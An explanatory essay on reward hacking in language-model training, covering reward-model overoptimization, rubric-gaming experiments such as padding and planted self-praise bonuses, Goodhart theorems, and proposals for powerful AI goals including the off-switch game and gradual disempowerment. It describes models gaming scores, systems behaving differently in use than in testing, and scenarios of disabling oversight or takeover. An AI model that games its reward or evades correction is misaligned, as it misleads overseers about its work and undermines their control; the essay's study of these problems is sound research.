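Companies that build language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also have to choose a number to reward. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, but this alone does not make its answers helpful or true. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question, a scoring system rates them, and the training program makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

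Few government targets put as much pressure on a number as reinforcement learning does. English hospital staff kept up work that no target rewarded, whereas reinforcement learning pushes only towards a higher score. The model's earlier behaviour gives some protection, and developers often preserve it by subtracting a penalty from the score as the model moves away from its starting point. If the scoring system gives too much credit to a certain kind of answer, training makes such answers more common. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it requires no intention to cheat.

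### How an answer gets its score

One common scoring system is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer they will prefer. It gives each answer a number r, chosen so that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r of B − r of A))

If a reward model scores answer A one point above answer B, it predicts that about 73 per cent of people will prefer A. A two-point lead raises that to 88 per cent. People's preferences depend on accuracy, clarity, length, politeness and much else, so a reward model is in effect a composite indicator, but nobody chose its weights and they are hard to read.

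A rubric makes the components visible. It lists criteria for a good answer to a particular question, each with a weight, and another language model acts as the judge:

score = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight

For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising the person to call an ambulance, 3 for naming likely causes and 2 for a clear layout. A well-organised list of causes that never mentions an ambulance would earn 5 of the 10 points, a score of 0.5. This is full substitution, as in Doing Business, because a point gained on one criterion makes up for a point lost on another. Developers use rubrics mainly for open-ended subjects such as medicine, because a computer can often check the answer to a maths or programming problem directly.

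### The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of answers changes as a system is optimized more strongly against a reward model. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They treated its scores as true quality and trained smaller reward models to match its choices between answers.

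The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-n selection, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The distance d between the selected answers and the starting model's usual answers grows slowly with n:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n)

The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With one answer d is 0, with 1,000 it is 2.4, and with 60,000 it is 3.2. True quality, counted from the starting model's level, followed the formula

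quality = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly it falls later. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting level at d = 10. These values are only illustrative, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers. If β were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, or about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

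Part of the shortfall is luck. The top-scoring answer is partly one that the reward model happened to overrate, just as the school with the highest pass rate is partly one that had a lucky year. This kind of luck slows the improvement but would not normally reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

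Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, though over a longer distance. The models came from the GPT-3 family, so the exact numbers are dated, but the pattern has recurred in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that adjust a model directly to people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original work gave no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, a gap that remained open for years.

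### Combining reward models and capping them

Combining several reward models might correct the mistakes of any one of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) with groups of five. In some groups, all five models were built from the same pretrained language model, while in others each was built from a different one, pretrained separately from scratch. The researchers used the reward models to choose among summaries of online posts, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with ordinary ones.

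| Summaries chosen by | Share that beat the ordinary summary |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with a shared origin | 87.3% |
| Five with separate origins | 90% |

Diversity among the five reward models helped, but all five still shared some mistakes. In the human comparisons for a chat assistant, about 8 per cent of answers contained lists, and people preferred answers with lists no more often than they rejected them. After training against the combined score, about half of the answers contained lists. Summaries roughly doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because omitting numbers avoids errors in them.

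Coste et al. (2024) were more optimistic in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They found that combining reward models cautiously and adding a small penalty for distance from the starting model prevented over-optimisation without reducing performance. But their preference labels were synthetic, while Eisenstein and colleagues used people's actual choices, in which errors are more likely to have common causes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding reward models to an ensemble removes their independent errors, and that training then converges on whatever bias they share.

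Another remedy is to stop rewarding each component once further increases no longer improve overall quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained a small language model to continue everyday conversations with two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. When they trained on either reward alone, overall quality rose and then fell. They called the turning point a proxy point and used it as a cap on the reward.

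During training, Moskovitz and colleagues' program raises a component's weight while its score is below the cap and lowers the weight once the score passes it. The caps resemble the sufficiency thresholds in Bhutan's happiness index. The researchers report that the caps improved quality, but that the best pair of caps differed from the two turning points found separately, because the rewards were correlated. A designer therefore can't set the caps one at a time.

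Finding the caps also requires a trusted measure of quality, at least for occasional checks. In this study, that measure was an average of other automatic scores rather than human opinion. The turning point may vary between training runs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a learned reward model, repeated the search several times and used the most cautious result.

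### Rubrics that reward too much and too little

In 2026 much of the research moved to rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two problems that correspond roughly to falsification and diversion. A judge may mark a criterion as met when it is not, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric omits something important.

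To measure false ticks, the researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a cheap judge or a stronger one. A panel of three leading AI models that played no part in the training checked the judge's ticks. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share, by weight, of the criteria the judge had just begun to tick were rejected by all three panel members. With the cheap judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine, while with the stronger judge it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

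False ticks typically came from criteria with two parts. If a rubric asked for a drug and its main side effect, for instance, the judge might accept an answer that named only the drug. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the cheap one made about seven times as many. A better judge is therefore worth paying for, as independent auditors were in Gujarat.

It did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical answers a model gave before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. Without the rubric, the panel's ratings on a seven-point scale changed as follows:

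| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

Answers grew longer, made more claims and got more of them wrong, probably because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also lists padding as one of the main ways models meet the wording of a rubric but not its purpose.

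The researchers did not test other weights, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline. They also trained each model only once, and the judges were AI systems, which might dislike long answers more than patients do. Still, the result is hard to dismiss because the same judges reversed their verdict when the rubric was removed.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted the flaws themselves, so they could say more about causes. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the starting model scored 42.8. Training without a planted flaw raised this to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise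 lowered it to 36.1.

Exploitation began sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature, because training then reinforced it even without the bonus. In the two experiments where exploitation never began, the starting model probably produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to affect training. This is only mildly reassuring, since exploitation might have begun in a longer training run.

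### Changing the criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to random weights by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. It tracked quality on questions from outside the training set, using a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge. The tests covered models of different sizes and included scientific questions.

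| Criteria left out at each step | Best score during training | Average score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out criteria lessened the decline but did not stop it. The gain on medical questions was only one or two points, and one of the smaller models gained nothing on them when half the criteria were missing. Stopping training at the peak, even with the full rubric, would have preserved more quality than randomly omitting criteria did.

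The method also differs from the lottery over roads and clinics, which relied on the official's dislike of risk. Reinforcement learning is not risk-averse in this way and, averaged over many draws, still pushes towards the full rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest that the omissions mostly add noise to rewards that depend on a single criterion, making a narrow trick harder to reinforce, though they regard this as an intuition rather than an established explanation.

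Duplicate criteria weaken the protection. If two criteria are nearly the same and each independently has an even chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to half and improved the results further.

The training score can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising after the peak. A stronger judge can show the peak but is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as long as training is instilling what the rubric asks for. In their four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

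A designer can also look for faults before training begins, much as Manheim recommended trying to game a metric before using it. *RubricArmor* (2026), for example, repairs the defects that make a rubric exploitable.

### A theorem about what the score leaves out

In the rubric experiments, quality fell when particular scores were the training target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when optimizing any incomplete score must eventually do harm. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine receives a score that includes only some of the attributes and maximizes it.

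Their example is a website that recommends articles. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Welfare is the sum of all four, but the score counts only the first two. The model represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the four attributes' squares at 100. The following example assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

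| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while welfare rises and then falls below its starting level. The machine first moves resources to neglected attributes, but later leaves the others with none. The result was better in the multitask model of roads and clinics because the bonus greatly increased the official's total effort, whereas here the resources are fixed.

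According to the theorem, welfare eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the score includes, if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The second condition strongly affects the size of the loss. The loss in the table is modest because diversity and wellbeing stop at zero, but it could be much larger if wellbeing could become deeply negative.

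Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two precautions work within their model. The first is for the machine to keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the score is a real gain in welfare. But that requires it to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep updating the score to cover whatever currently matters most. This works if the machine changes the world only a little between updates and reduces omitted attributes only when doing so raises the score. Without the second condition, it could do great damage for a tiny gain before anyone reacted, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately.

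The theorem concerns optimisation without limit, but developers normally stop a training run long before that extreme. It therefore doesn't predict how soon harm begins. The medical answers became fuller but less accurate, which fits the direction of change the theorem predicts but not the unlimited loss.

### Why rare, large errors matter

A score can also fail because it is occasionally very wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from

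measure = goal + error

and ask what happens to the goal as someone selects ever higher values of the measure. In most of their results, they assume that the error is independent of the goal, so that good and bad options are equally likely to be overrated. The answer then depends on the tails, meaning how often very large errors occur compared with very good options.

Suppose answers vary in true quality from 0 to 10, and the judge scores them accurately except for one in 10,000, which triggers a fault that adds between 100 and 1,000 points. The highest-scoring of 10 answers will usually have a quality of about 9. Among 100,000 answers, about ten will have faulty scores, and the one with the largest fault will score highest. Its quality will be about 5 on average, no better than an answer picked at random.

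If the errors and true quality both follow bell curves, extreme errors are so rare that further selection keeps improving quality. If quality has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail, quality levels off as selection continues. If the errors follow a power law, which makes enormous errors much more common, quality rises and then falls, as in the example.

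If a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal and its errors follow a bell curve, the rough formula of El-Mhamdi and Hoang implies that it stays useful even for choosing the top one in 50 billion options. But if the errors follow a power law, selecting more narrowly than the top 14 per cent can backfire. A high correlation across ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that a measure will still work when pushed to an extreme.

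If a measure's error is independent of the goal, selecting on the measure is at worst roughly as good as choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the largest errors occur among the worst options, selection can make the goal worse without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that even when the goal and the error are related, selection still improves the goal if both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error.

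Their other example has power-law errors, with large errors concentrated on bad options. The goal then sinks towards its minimum, in proportion to

1 ÷ m^(b − 1)

where m is the value of the measure that an option must exceed, and a larger b means that very large errors are rarer. Raising m tenfold divides the expected goal by 100 if b is 3, but by 1,000 if b is 4. In this case, making extreme errors rarer makes the collapse faster. The reason is that an error of a given size then points to an even worse option.

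Dependence of this sort probably matters more for rubrics than long tails do. A rubric score can't exceed 1, which limits the size of any single error, yet quality still fell in the experiments. Yang and colleagues found that training led to formulaic answers that earned credit from the weaker judge but not from the stronger one. The theorems describe selection from a fixed set of options, whereas reinforcement learning also creates new kinds of answer. These give flaws more chances to appear, and a tail estimated from the starting model's answers may miss them.

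### Two composites meant to capture welfare

Most of these scores stand for the quality of an answer. A few AI projects have used composites that stand for how well people's lives go. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce trained an AI system to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded them and built houses. The tax-setter's reward was

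equality × productivity

where equality is based on the Gini coefficient and productivity is total income. If equality is 0.6 and income is 100, the product is 60. A tax that raises equality to 0.7 but cuts income to 90 gives 63, so the system would choose it. Like a geometric mean, a product rewards balance, and a society in which one person has everything scores zero.

The researchers reported that the learned taxes raised the product of equality and productivity 16 per cent above what taxes based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez achieved. The simulated workers had also learned to lower their tax bills by alternating between high and low incomes, so the learned policy had to succeed despite some gaming. But the result came from a simulation whose rules the researchers had written. The product also shares an old fault of GDP, the omission of leisure. The simulated workers disliked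 work, but the tax-setter's reward counted only what they earned.

Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) took a broader view of welfare in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*. Their Flourishing AI Benchmark tests language models with 1,229 questions about seven areas of life, including health, relationships, finances, character, and faith and spirituality. Other language models grade many of the answers, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven area scores.

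The benchmark is a test, not a training reward. If a developer trained a model on it, the geometric mean would give the largest reward for improving the model's weakest area. If that area were faith and spirituality, the easiest way to raise the score might be to bring religion into conversations about debt or insomnia, whether or not the user wanted it.

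## What powerful AI systems should be told to aim at

A rubric covers one question at a time. An AI system that manages a company's purchasing or a ministry's budget for months needs a wider idea of success that also covers situations nobody listed. One proposal is to judge the system by economic output, and another is to use measures of wellbeing. Some researchers would rather leave the goal open and have the system keep learning it from people. Others want richer accounts of what people value, shared by machines and institutions. Governments' experience with targets is relevant to all of these proposals if AI systems respond to targets roughly as officials do.

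### Officials and AI systems

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward given to an AI system with a contract given to an employee. A contract for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday is unlikely to mention hurricanes, because people can't foresee every event and it would cost too much to write them all down. The paper concludes that mistakes in rewards are as routine as these gaps in contracts, and mostly unavoidable.

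People cope with incomplete contracts because they know a great deal that the contract leaves out. Someone paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase in the way, because they expect that if they broke it they would have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Unwritten expectations like the worker's probably protected patients in English hospitals. Today's language models have more to go on than the robot, since they have learned from human writing that people don't want their vases broken. But training for a score can weaken good behaviour, as it did in the rubric experiments.

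Other differences make the record of distorted targets either more or less worrying for AI.

| How AI systems differ from officials | Effect on the warning |
|---|---|
| They can try thousands of ways to raise a score | Strengthens it |
| They can exploit a flaw many times before anyone corrects the target | Strengthens it |
| They talk to the people whose opinions decide their score | Strengthens it |
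| Copies of one system share the same faults | Strengthens it |
| They need no salary, promotion or bribe | Weakens it, if training gave them the intended goal |
| Developers can test them with and without a target | Weakens it, if they behave the same way outside the test |
| Developers can inspect and retrain them | Weakens it, if developers notice the fault |

The problem with the least precedent is that an AI system could influence the people being measured. Frey and Stutzer expected a government that targeted happiness to tamper with the survey. Chinese officials could stuff cotton into an air monitor, but they could not easily change how residents felt about smog. An assistant that millions of people consult every day could change how people answer the survey, by flattering them or lowering what they hope for.

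Distortion would also be harder to detect if every report shared the same fault. Only some Chinese cities seem to have falsified their air readings, so the others could be used for comparison. If a single model had written every city's report, the same fault could have appeared in all of them.

On the other hand, developers can run experiments that no ministry can. They can train two copies of a system that differ only in their target, test both in the same thousand situations, and compare the results on a measure that neither was trained on. When they find a fault, they can retrain every copy, while a ministry has to persuade or replace its officials one by one. Tests can still mislead. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe how a system may learn a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training and testing but different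 behaviour in use.

The record of governments also can't show how bad the worst case would be, because every official in it depended on a functioning society. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, discuss the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued far enough, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a model would need in order to help test it. For example, the system in the model must be able to take apart almost anything around it and get around restrictions, perhaps by acting through people or copies of itself.

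The official choosing between roads and clinics can't do any of this, so that example isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis. A model that met all the conditions might be too complicated to solve, and an experiment would be reckless if the hypothesis were true.

### Economic output

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". This is a milestone rather than a goal for the machine, but contract theory contains an argument for using economic results as the goal too.

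Suppose an extra hour of a manager's work earns a firm 100, but the effort means the manager will work it only for at least 60. A manager who receives half the profits would get 50 and so would not work the extra hour. Buying the firm would change that decision, because the manager would then get the full 100. The owner also needs no detailed instructions, because anything that affects the business affects the profit.

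Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers could borrow this idea when they can't specify a task fully. A system that labels photographs on a social network might also earn rewards for the network's growth and advertising revenue, and lose them for bad publicity. Google's software once labelled black people as gorillas. A simple accuracy score would count this as one more wrong label, but the error probably hurt Google on all those commercial measures because it offended widely shared values.

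This is a good argument for adding broad commercial measures to a narrow one, but not for maximising profit alone. Markets serve everyone's interests well only under conditions that rarely hold, such as no monopolies and a price on every harm to third parties. People can't fully trade some things they care about, including fair treatment and looking after their own children. Even a perfect market gives little weight to people who start with little, so a system that maximised market value would meet a poor family's wishes mainly to the extent that the family could pay.

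Growth has done a great deal for poor families, as Pritchett insists. The most serious objection to making growth the goal of powerful AI is that those gains may have depended on something AI could remove.

### Would growth still benefit people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies have served people fairly well because they have depended on people as workers and customers. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Customers can pay mainly because they are workers too. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would no longer supply most people's spending money, and firms might find it more profitable to serve other firms run by AI.

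| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 70 | 90 |
| Data centres, other investment and government spending | 30 | 910 |
| GDP | 100 | 1,000 |

If GDP grew tenfold while household consumption rose by less than a third, people would be richer than before but would direct only a small part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some people couldn't afford necessities even though the economy was booming.

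The close correlation between GDP and welfare comes from economies in which people did the work and most of the spending. If that changed, the correlation could weaken even if no one falsified GDP or targeted it. Singapore already has a mild gap between GDP and welfare, because its consumption is low relative to its GDP.

Governments might also lose some of their reasons to look after people. They have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies and relied on AI for its policing might have even less reason to listen to its citizens.

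One remedy is for the state to tax the AI companies and share out the money. One objection is that this shifts the burden to the state, which people would then depend on even though it no longer depended on them. Companies and countries that keep people in charge may also lose ground to competitors that don't.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a related danger in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he expects machine learning to improve our ability to "get what we can measure", which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Recorded crime, for instance, is easier to measure than safety. A powerful system told to reduce recorded crime might prevent burglaries, but it might also discourage victims from reporting them. The figures would look like progress every year, but people would find it increasingly hard to tell whether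 they were safer. Christiano also feared that training would produce systems that try to expand their own influence and could eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe only processes that reinforce one another and leave out resistance. Workers strike, voters change governments, and people act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear a bank run cause one by withdrawing their money. The prospect of powerful AI could therefore provoke a political upheaval before machines take over much work. He borrows a historian's image in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

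This is a strong objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues don't treat it that way. They propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and measuring how many corporate decisions AI makes. Their argument also suggests that resistance has to come early, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer that no longer needs the strikers.

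People also do not have to work to matter. Most pensioners have stopped working but still have money and votes, and Norway has earned enormous sums from oil without neglecting its citizens. Norway was a well-run democracy before it found oil, which suggests that institutions can survive such a change if they are already strong. But its government still depends on its people in many other ways, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

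Another reply is that people could live on shares in AI companies. Against this, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to industrialists. But many of those families stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

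GDP would be a poor goal for systems that can change what the economy produces and for whom, even if parts of the scenario are wrong. The typical household's consumption would be a better goal, since data centres can't raise it unless someone benefits, but it would still omit health, leisure and people's say in what happens next.

### Wellbeing as a goal or a check

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, has one, IEEE 7010, for assessing how AI affects wellbeing. According to IEEE (2020), it covers unintended as well as intended effects and draws on established wellbeing indices. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write the standard, explain the procedure in their paper *IEEE 7010*. A company asks users and others what its product might do to them, then chooses indicators from twelve areas of life,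 including health, work, community and satisfaction with life. It puts these on a dashboard, collects data before and after people start using the product, improves the product and repeats the process.

The company is also supposed to collect data on similar people who don't use the product. Suppose users' average life satisfaction falls from 6.8 to 6.5, while that of non-users falls from 6.9 to 6.8. Then

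(6.5 − 6.8) − (6.8 − 6.9) = −0.2

and the product may have cost its users 0.2 points. But perhaps people turned to it because their lives were already getting worse. And if it harmed a whole town, non-users would suffer too and the comparison would understate the damage.

IEEE 7010 is a voluntary recommended practice. In 2020, Schiff and colleagues knew of no case studies of its use, so it is hard to judge. Its main attraction is that it treats wellbeing as something to check, without requiring a machine to maximise it.

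*Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) goes further and proposes building such measures into managers' targets and the algorithms themselves. It reconstructs two cases in which companies did something similar. In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to pursue "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. The company surveyed thousands of users about what they found meaningful, and its software began to favour posts that it predicted would start conversations between friends. Related changes to video reduced the time people spent on Facebook by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day.

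For years YouTube tried to increase the time people spent watching. From 2015 it also surveyed viewers about whether they were satisfied. When it stopped recommending lurid tabloid-style videos, watch time among the affected viewers fell by half a per cent within three weeks, but after three months it was higher than before. Companies evidently will give up some watch time for the sake of users, and they don't always lose much by it in the long run.

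Neither company published evidence that people's lives improved. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook's own researchers had warned in internal documents that the new ranking rewarded outrage. An angry post can attract hundreds of comments, and each one counts as an interaction. The research Facebook had cited, which linked active use of social media to wellbeing, described how people behaved before the company began to promote posts that got people interacting.

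Stray also warns that making each user happier may not help a community. A navigation app can please every driver by sending them all down a quiet street whose residents have never used the app. Measured polarisation can fall because a minority has stopped speaking. He therefore wants the people affected to help choose the metrics, and companies to keep changing the metrics as others learn to exploit them. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics* says that surveys contain useful information, but that optimising for the answers alone is likely to fail in predictable ways.

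Given the experience with test scores and waiting times, developers could keep independent wellbeing surveys as an audit and train the system on other measures. If they reward the system for the survey answers, they need another way to find out whether users are better off or have only learned to say they are.

### Leaving the goal open

A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it. Hadfield-Menell and others analysed this in 2017 as the off-switch game. Suppose a system is considering an action that is worth 10 to people if the system has understood their wishes and −14 if it hasn't, and it thinks both are equally likely.

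| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 14 = −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Ask someone who always judges correctly | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Asking is best because the person will stop the action if it is harmful. For the same reason, the system gains nothing by disabling its off switch.

The system's incentive to ask weakens if people make mistakes. Suppose the person judges wrongly one time in five, and the system is now 95 per cent sure that it has understood what they want. By its own estimate, acting without asking is worth 8.8, while asking is worth about 7.5. If that confidence is justified, little is lost. But if the system is confident and wrong, it will act without asking just when people most need to stop it.

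The right to intervene is also of little use without the knowledge to use it well. China's central government had authority over its cities for years before it could see their true pollution readings. People who supervise AI may face the same problem if the AI's work is too fast and complicated to follow.

Bengio and colleagues propose giving the most capable systems no goals about the world. Their "Scientist AI" has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that answers questions with probabilities. It would not plan or act. To keep its forecasts from influencing events, it could answer as if it did not exist. It could help researchers and serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

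Someone would still have to define harm and choose the limit. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and an agent takes 1,000 unrelated actions that all just pass, the chance of at least one harmful result is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

so the limit has to cover whole plans as well as single steps. An agent under pressure to get things done may also find actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates, much as language models find answers that a cheap judge overrates.

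Bengio and colleagues reply that their system should become more accurate with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution. This would be an advantage over a reward whose flaws do more harm the harder a system optimizes for it. But their proposal is still a research plan, and they are asking companies that compete to sell AI agents to put more effort into systems that don't act.

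### Values in writing and in institutions

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that making an AI system do what an organisation wants is not enough if the organisation has the wrong goal. For example, a person may join a social network for friendship, while the platform counts daily active users, advertisers count views and investors look at quarterly revenue. An AI system that did exactly what the company wanted could still leave that person lonely.

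They blame this partly on how computers and institutions record values. Data on choices show what people did but not why, so four hours of scrolling looks the same whether the user enjoyed it or couldn't stop. Written principles can be more detailed but may not settle what to do. An instruction to "be helpful", for instance, leaves open whether a student with a take-home exam should get the answers, an explanation or a refusal.

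The leading laboratories mostly guide their models with written principles. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions from the company above those from developers and users. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 relies mainly on its models' good judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions, and gives special priority to not undermining human oversight. Both documents combine prohibitions that serve as minimum standards with continuing human correction, and neither makes a numerical measure of human welfare the goal.

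The complaint about vagueness applies more to short lists of principles than to long documents that explain their reasons. But training a model to follow written principles still requires measurement. In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges which of two answers better fits the principles, and its judgements become a reward. A flaw in the judging model can then shape the trained model, even if the principles are sound.

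Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which record the reasons behind people's choices and how their values fit together. In an experiment they describe, a language model interviewed Americans about questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. People who began by quoting the Bible often went on to consider things such as whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser in a given situation. Afterwards, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

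That is impressive for such a divisive question, but a fair procedure is not evidence that the advice would help the girl. The interviewer may also have steered people towards uncontroversial answers.

Under the proposal for markets, intermediaries would bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay an AI company according to how much it improved their lives, as judged by the users' own values. This would give the company a much better incentive to help users than subscriptions do. But because large sums of money would depend on a measure of flourishing, the company might recruit people whose lives were about to improve anyway. Edelman and colleagues treat resistance to manipulation as an open problem and say their approach is still mostly theoretical.

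Ordinary institutions could provide some of the protection before anyone completes a theory of value. An intermediary could have outsiders measure users' wellbeing under rules like those that made factory auditors in Gujarat more honest.
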